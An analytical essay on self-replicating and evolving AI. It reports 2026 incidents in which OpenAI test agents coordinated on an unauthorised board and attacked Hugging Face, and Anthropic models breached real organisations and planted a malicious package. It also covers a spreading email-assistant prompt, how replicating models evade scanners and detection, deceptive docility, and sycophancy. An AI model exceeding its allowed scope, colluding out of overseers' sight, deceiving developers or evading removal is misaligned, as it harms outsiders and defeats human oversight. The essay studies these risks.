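So far, people have mostly used language models as tools in their own attacks. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the programming agent Claude Code carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work and humans stepped in at four to six decision points. The agent did not copy itself, and it relied on a model that Anthropic could monitor and cut off. Researchers have also built a prompt that spreads between AI email assistants. An assistant that reads the prompt in one message includes it in others, so the prompt spreads without the assistants copying themselves. This resembles the corrupted status reports on the ARPANET, except that a prompt can also tell the assistant to do other things.

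From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. This is the best-known case of AI agents attacking an outside organisation without anyone intending it. OpenAI (August 2026), in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, traced the attack to a swarm of its own agents, which were taking part in an internal test of their hacking ability and should not have attacked anything outside it.

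METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents took part in the test, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Press reports said the agents were apparently looking for the test's answers, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how its scoring software worked; in either case, their reason for attacking came from the test.

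The attack spread through messages between agents that OpenAI had already started, so it needed no new ones. Public accounts describe a break-in at Hugging Face, but none reports that the agents set up a copy of their model there. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had all the test's records, but it realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. A developer can at least switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not switch off a copy that the agents had set up elsewhere.

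Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test machines online. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to reach the internet. One model also put a malicious software package in a public repository, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that it ran on 15 systems. A program written by an AI system had thus run on outsiders' computers by accident, but that does not make it a self-replicator.

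Both companies were testing their models without some of the safeguards used in the public versions, and both had given the models hacking tasks, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often ordinary use would go wrong. But they do show that a capable system can reach outside targets through a flaw in its containment or a misunderstanding between two organisations. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that such systems can copy themselves when told to. No AI system is known to have escaped by accident and then set up working copies of itself on other people's machines.

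### What limits a spreading model

Hardware is probably the tightest limit, because only a small share of the servers on the internet have processors that can run a capable model. This limit loosened noticeably in 2026. The Qwen model with 27 billion weights did better in Air and colleagues' test than the one with 122 billion, and needed one data-centre processor instead of two. Models of its size can fit on the best graphics cards for home computers. The Toronto worm needed only some machines with suitable processors, because copies on weak machines could send their requests to a model on a stronger machine. If that machine became unavailable, the copies switched to another.

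The size of the files slows replication but does not prevent it. Sending 119 gigabytes takes 2.6 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and a complete replication in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes on faster connections. In a few runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where they are publicly available, instead of transferring them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. A copy of an agent that runs on an openly available model could therefore start as a small program that downloads the weights.

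An agent that paid to rent its hardware would need an income. One data-centre processor of the kind the smaller Qwen model used costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month, so a thousand copies would cost roughly a million dollars a month. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost per additional machine at zero because the worm steals its computing power. But the theft takes processor time from the machines' owners, who may notice slower work or a higher electricity bill.

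Large file transfers, heavy processor use and network scans could reveal a spreading model. Air and colleagues warn that ordinary AI work produces many of the same signs, and they cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. The Toronto worm took control of half its test network in half that time, although it made no attempt to hide. But it spreads more slowly than a conventional worm, which gives watchful defenders much more time to respond, and dividing a network into separate sections would remove the easy access it had in the test.

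Removing an openly available model would be harder than stopping OpenAI's agents. No company can switch it off everywhere, and a software patch blocks only one of the many ways the model might find to break into a computer. Defenders would have to find every copy that could still spread. In the Toronto laboratory, one overlooked copy was enough to restart the outbreak.

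## The dispute over whether AI could evolve outside human control

When defenders miss one copy of a spreading program, that copy goes on to reproduce. If something heritable helped it hide, its descendants will hide well too, and the program has begun to evolve. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether this could happen to AI systems and how dangerous it would be. Nobody has observed it outside a laboratory, so they rely heavily on analogies with animals, germs and markets. Such arguments can expose a hidden assumption or a word that changes meaning partway through, but they cannot establish how likely an event is. Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence when they have read one another's work.

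### The case that selection is already under way

The boldest claim is that AI systems are already evolving by natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, builds his case on four premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble older ones, and some kinds spread more than others.
2. Any population that meets these three conditions evolves by natural selection, whether or not it is alive.
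3. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection intense and weaken attempts to steer it.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that humans could lose control of them once they are more intelligent than people.

The three conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. AI systems meet them easily, because Hendrycks does not require a system to copy itself. If a company trains a new model from scratch but reuses the design and data of its last one, he counts that as inheritance. His example is web browsers. Chrome attracted users with new features, Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Chrome. In this sense natural selection acts on ordinary products that never copy themselves, so the second premise is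 true but less alarming than it sounds.

Hendrycks supports the third premise by pointing to a loss of transparency. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They cannot read what a language model has learned in the same way, and some of its abilities surprise them after release. Developers accepted this because the newer methods performed better. He expects companies to gradually hand over decisions to AI for the same reason. Companies that tell their AI agents never to break the law would then lose business to companies that tell their agents not to get caught.

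By selfish behaviour, Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males leave more cubs of their own. An AI agent might similarly outlast others by being hard to switch off, or by seeming useful when it is not. But he also counts a system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people without work, even if it has no concept of a person, so a spreadsheet that replaced bookkeepers would count. His conclusion follows only if the fourth premise is about a much narrower kind of selfishness, in which a system resists human control.

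Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value $\bar z$ of a trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes that arise in copying. The equation doesn't involve genes, so it applies to software as well as to lions. But it doesn't determine whether the covariance is positive or negative.

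Suppose the trait is a tendency to resist shutdown. Resistant agents finish more tasks, so people copy them 20 per cent more often, but developers find and discard a fraction $d$ of them before they can be copied. Resistant agents then leave $1.2(1-d)$ copies for every copy the others leave. The tendency spreads if $d$ is below one sixth, or about 17 per cent, and dies out if $d$ is higher, but Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases.

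### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich criticize this gap in the argument. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce.

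They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. AI systems are domesticated by this definition, since people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. The boundary between the two categories is also blurred. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

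Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places populations nearer to or further from typical natural selection along several dimensions. Typical cases involve small, undirected changes, inheritance from only a few parents, and selection without foresight. AI development is further from these cases because developers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rival companies, which mixes lines of descent. Most computer viruses are also marginal cases, because they multiply without any source of variation.

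Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he argues that competition dictates most of the choices people nominally make, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection is not useful. A developer who breeds out selfish traits may lose the market to one who does not. Boudry and Friederich respond that some technologies became safer under competition. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions.

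They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft or reactors, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it much less well. AI can also harm outsiders who have no say in whether it is used. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines because they would be on board in a crash, but Hugging Face was not a customer of the test that led to the attack on it in July 2026. When the harm falls on outsiders, customers have little reason to avoid unsafe products, so the pressure to make them safer has to come from regulation and liability law.

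A capable agent might also realise that developers discard selfish systems, and act docile until they release it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent has a reason to pretend only if it is already selfish, so pretence cannot explain how it became selfish.

That is a fair point about evolution, but an agent could have a reason to avoid shutdown without evolving one. According to instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals all have reason to preserve themselves, because they can't finish a task once somebody has switched them off. The two philosophers leave this argument out of their paper. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry objects that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

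### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute widened in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on survival in an open environment, and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

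They think AI research is moving from breeding towards ecosystems. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a program from an archive of coding agents, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The agents' coding ability also helps to produce later versions, so the system gets better at improving itself. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the two sets of programming problems used as tests, and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild. He is right about this example, which is a breeder scenario where a language model supplies unusually inventive variations.

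Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have a better objection to the comparison with dogs. Breeders selected animals and plants for traits such as fur, milk or the size of corn cobs, which didn't affect whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because of their greater cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess computers now far outplay every grandmaster and have not become harder to control, but they are a poor test because they can act only on a chessboard. Skill at breaking into computers directly affects how easily people can control an AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of that skill.

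The article also warns that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. A self-replicating system would also compete with people for resources, whether or not it understood what it was doing. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of animals might do serious harm if there were enough of them and they cooperated like ants or wasps.

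This is plausible, but it gives no support to the idea that the process would end in a general intelligence.

### Evolution with ready-made parts

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI could evolve without building each ability out of small random changes, which the usual objection about time assumes is necessary. They propose a kind of plug-and-play evolution, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria copying resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutations. A language model could predict which function it needs to survive or replicate, find code that performs it, and add that code to itself. Copies could also inherit what their parents had learned.

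A rough example shows how much time this might save. Suppose a program has three gaps, and each needs one particular function from a library of 10,000. If the program chooses at random, it finds the right combination once in $10^{12}$ attempts on average ($10{,}000^3$). If a language model can narrow each choice to ten candidates that include the right one, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Writing the functions by mutation would take far longer than either method.

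Iliopoulos and colleagues imagined viruses that would borrow functions from the operating system, but these viruses had no way to tell which function they needed or how to call it. A language model can supply that knowledge, as it did for the Toronto worm, but the knowledge has to exist first. Plug-and-play evolution could speed up a system that people have already made capable, but it doesn't explain how stray code would become capable.

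Boudry and Friederich draw a very different conclusion from similar facts. They argue that natural selection weakens when innovations jump between lineages and an intelligent agent plans the changes, and that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to leave its own development to blind trial and error. They are right that a population that plans its own improvements is not evolving blindly, but it could still be dangerous because humans do not control it.

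### Why imperfect control favours evasion

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect attempts to control evolving AI to favour the programs that escape control, unless the control is completely effective. Antibiotics have the same effect on bacteria, killing the susceptible ones and leaving the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose that one copy in 10,000 can evade a scanner, and that each sweep removes 99 per cent of the others. Evaders make up about 1 per cent of the population after one sweep, half of it after two and 99 per cent after three. If each sweep removed more of the other copies, evaders would become the majority sooner.

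In that example the evaders exist from the start. If there are none, an imperfect scanner can still wipe out the population, but only if it does so before an evader appears. If a population of a million copies multiplies tenfold between sweeps and each sweep again removes 99 per cent, the population shrinks to a tenth of its size in every cycle and produces about ten million new copies before it dies out. If one new copy in a billion gains the ability to evade the scanner, the chance that at least one evader appears is about 1 per cent. If one in a million gains it, an evader is almost certain to appear.

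How good a scanner must be therefore depends largely on where the variation comes from. An imperfect scanner is often good enough against an ordinary worm, which changes only through random errors. It is much less likely to be good enough against a worm that uses a language model to edit its own code, as the Toronto worm did.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which called the article's assessment of how near the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and *What Does AI Want?* is Boudry's response to them.

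The reply begins with the precautionary principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration: a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. During COVID, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he allows that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

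The version of the principle that Müller and colleagues quote covers only cost-effective measures, so it does not fully support their position. It is also a rule for acting under uncertainty, so it provides no evidence about how near the danger is, which was Boudry's question. Müller and colleagues also find it alarming that Hendrycks's intuition converges with their own, but the two judgements are not independent, because they had drawn on his paper for part of their argument.

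Müller and colleagues add that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. But a breeder's mistake may produce one vicious dog, whereas every copy of a flawed model has the same flaw. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, so a model that people use ten million times a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

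Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks language models only imitate the deceivers in their training text. If the deceptive markings on a moth's wings work, its genes leave more copies, but once developers have released a model, its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Selection cannot refine deception without such feedback. The lack of feedback matters less to an operator whom a model has misled, and Boudry admits that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

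But Boudry's claim that a model has nothing at stake seems too strong. In his earlier essay, he wrote that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, which behaviours persist in later releases depends partly on which ones developers detect.

Müller and colleagues cite two studies to show that the threat is near. They present the Fudan group's 2025 study as a case of self-replication without explicit prompting, and Air and colleagues' study as one of "unauthorized self-copying", although Air and colleagues had told their models to break in and make the copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that the ability to copy makes possible a shift from breeding to an ecosystem. Boudry's response does not discuss either study, although they are the most direct evidence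 in the reply on how near a feral population might be.

In the original article, Müller and colleagues had also asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they were referring to the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans, which were known before the pandemic and which stricter regulation could have constrained. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all these routes, since many epidemiologists thought influenza the most likely cause of the next pandemic. He expects troublesome forms of feral AI to be very hard to predict as well, which gives little reason to worry less about them.

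On 10 July, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accepted the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argued that regulators cannot easily use it without something to measure. They want developers to check AI systems for five properties:

- The system can start new instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
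- Rewriting, merging or further training can vary them.
- Rewards, markets or attempts at removal favour some variants over others.
- The system has access to an environment such as a browser, cloud servers or robots.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to record each system's ancestry and could not release any agent that acquires cloud servers or deploys itself without supervision.

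An ordinary worm has most of these properties but no useful source of variation. The Toronto worm arguably had all five, though only inside a laboratory and with little time for selection. OpenAI's agents had access to outside systems in July and shared information, but no public account describes them starting new agents. The list therefore separates these cases sensibly. However, Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, and their letter contains prohibitions but no numbers. An obvious candidate for a measure is the average number of new copies each copy makes without human help.

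### Whether many breeders amount to blind selection

Anyone can download an openly available model, modify it and pass it on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than breeding, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. A company may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking. Boudry counters that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred animals without central direction. Varied preferences should make AI more diverse, as they did with dogs, making a single selfish type less likely.

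Varied preferences cancel out, but shared ones add up, and almost everyone wants an agent that finishes its work without asking for help. If agents that ignore limits finish slightly more work, people may spread that habit without wanting or noticing it. With an advantage of 5 per cent per release, agents with the habit would grow from 10 per cent of the population to 23 per cent over 20 releases. Darwin called this kind of process unconscious selection and treated it as intermediate between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

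Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be a real example. Hendrycks warned that training on human approval could encourage it. Boudry mentions it as a sign that the market strongly favours obedient systems. Both may be right, but few users would knowingly choose flattery over accurate answers.

These agents still spread only because people copy them, and they would stop if people lost interest. Boudry is right to insist on this difference. Many breeders can produce traits that nobody chose, but that does not by itself enable a program to reproduce without permission.

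### Whether an arms race would stay bounded

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and that defenders would find it very hard to eliminate them completely. He does not expect this to end the world, because malware writers and defenders have fought for decades without a true catastrophe, parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and docile AI systems could hunt the feral ones. He thinks the danger would be existential only if an AI improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

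The history of malware is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because people wrote nearly all the important improvements on both sides. It shows mainly that human defenders can keep up with human attackers. The comparison with parasites is also uncertain. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, and a spreading AI would at first similarly depend on people for electricity and working hardware. But competitors for the same resources can drive each other to extinction. Boudry himself mentions the large animals that humans wiped out in the late Pleistocene, though he adds that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, a far more capable opponent than those animals were.

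The outcome may depend on whether attackers or defenders work faster. If attackers find a new method every ten days and defenders take two days to counter each one, an average of 0.2 methods are uncountered at any time. If attackers find one every day, the average rises to two. Defenders could then lower it to 0.5 by responding in half a day. Both sides can use AI to work faster, so we can't tell from the past record who would gain more. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in July, which is not encouraging, but the Toronto worm also spread slowly.

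### What each view implies for the three accidents

Hendrycks, his critics and the biologists all accept that blind evolution among self-replicating AI systems would be dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete and centralised human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. These writers disagree about how close such evolution is and how bad the outcome would be.

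None of them argues that evolving AI could start without someone writing it. Hendrycks starts from products that companies build, and the PNAS article starts from modern AI methods. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* says computers could succeed humans only if they learned to replicate entirely without human intervention and kept getting better at it. Stray code is nowhere near meeting that condition. Even if these experts are right that evolving AI would be dangerous, that does not make a scrambled file more likely to start evolving.

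The antibiotic argument applies directly to malware drift, since scanners already select for variants they miss. Boudry's view implies a persistent nuisance that defenders can contain. The view of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry implies that the risk should rise sharply once malware carries or queries a language model, because ready-made abilities can then replace lucky mutations.

The disagreement matters most for accidental release, which Boudry and Friederich say they cannot completely rule out. A released model would start with the habits its developers had given it. Domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped for life in the wild, but *Getting Back to Nature* points out that animals and plants have still gone feral.

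Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would take many generations of blind selection to evolve, unless somebody programmed it, but he mentions thousands of generations in one essay and millions in another. At one generation an hour, roughly what a replication took in Air and colleagues' tests, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. At the Toronto worm's pace of about 1.4 days per generation, a thousand would take almost four years and a million about 3,800 years. Hendrycks thinks several generations could fit into a few minutes, far faster than in either test. Defenders might have anything from weeks to centuries to remove the copies if resistance to deletion has to evolve, but the first copy to escape could already resist deletion if instrumental convergence or the imitation of human text is enough to produce that resistance.
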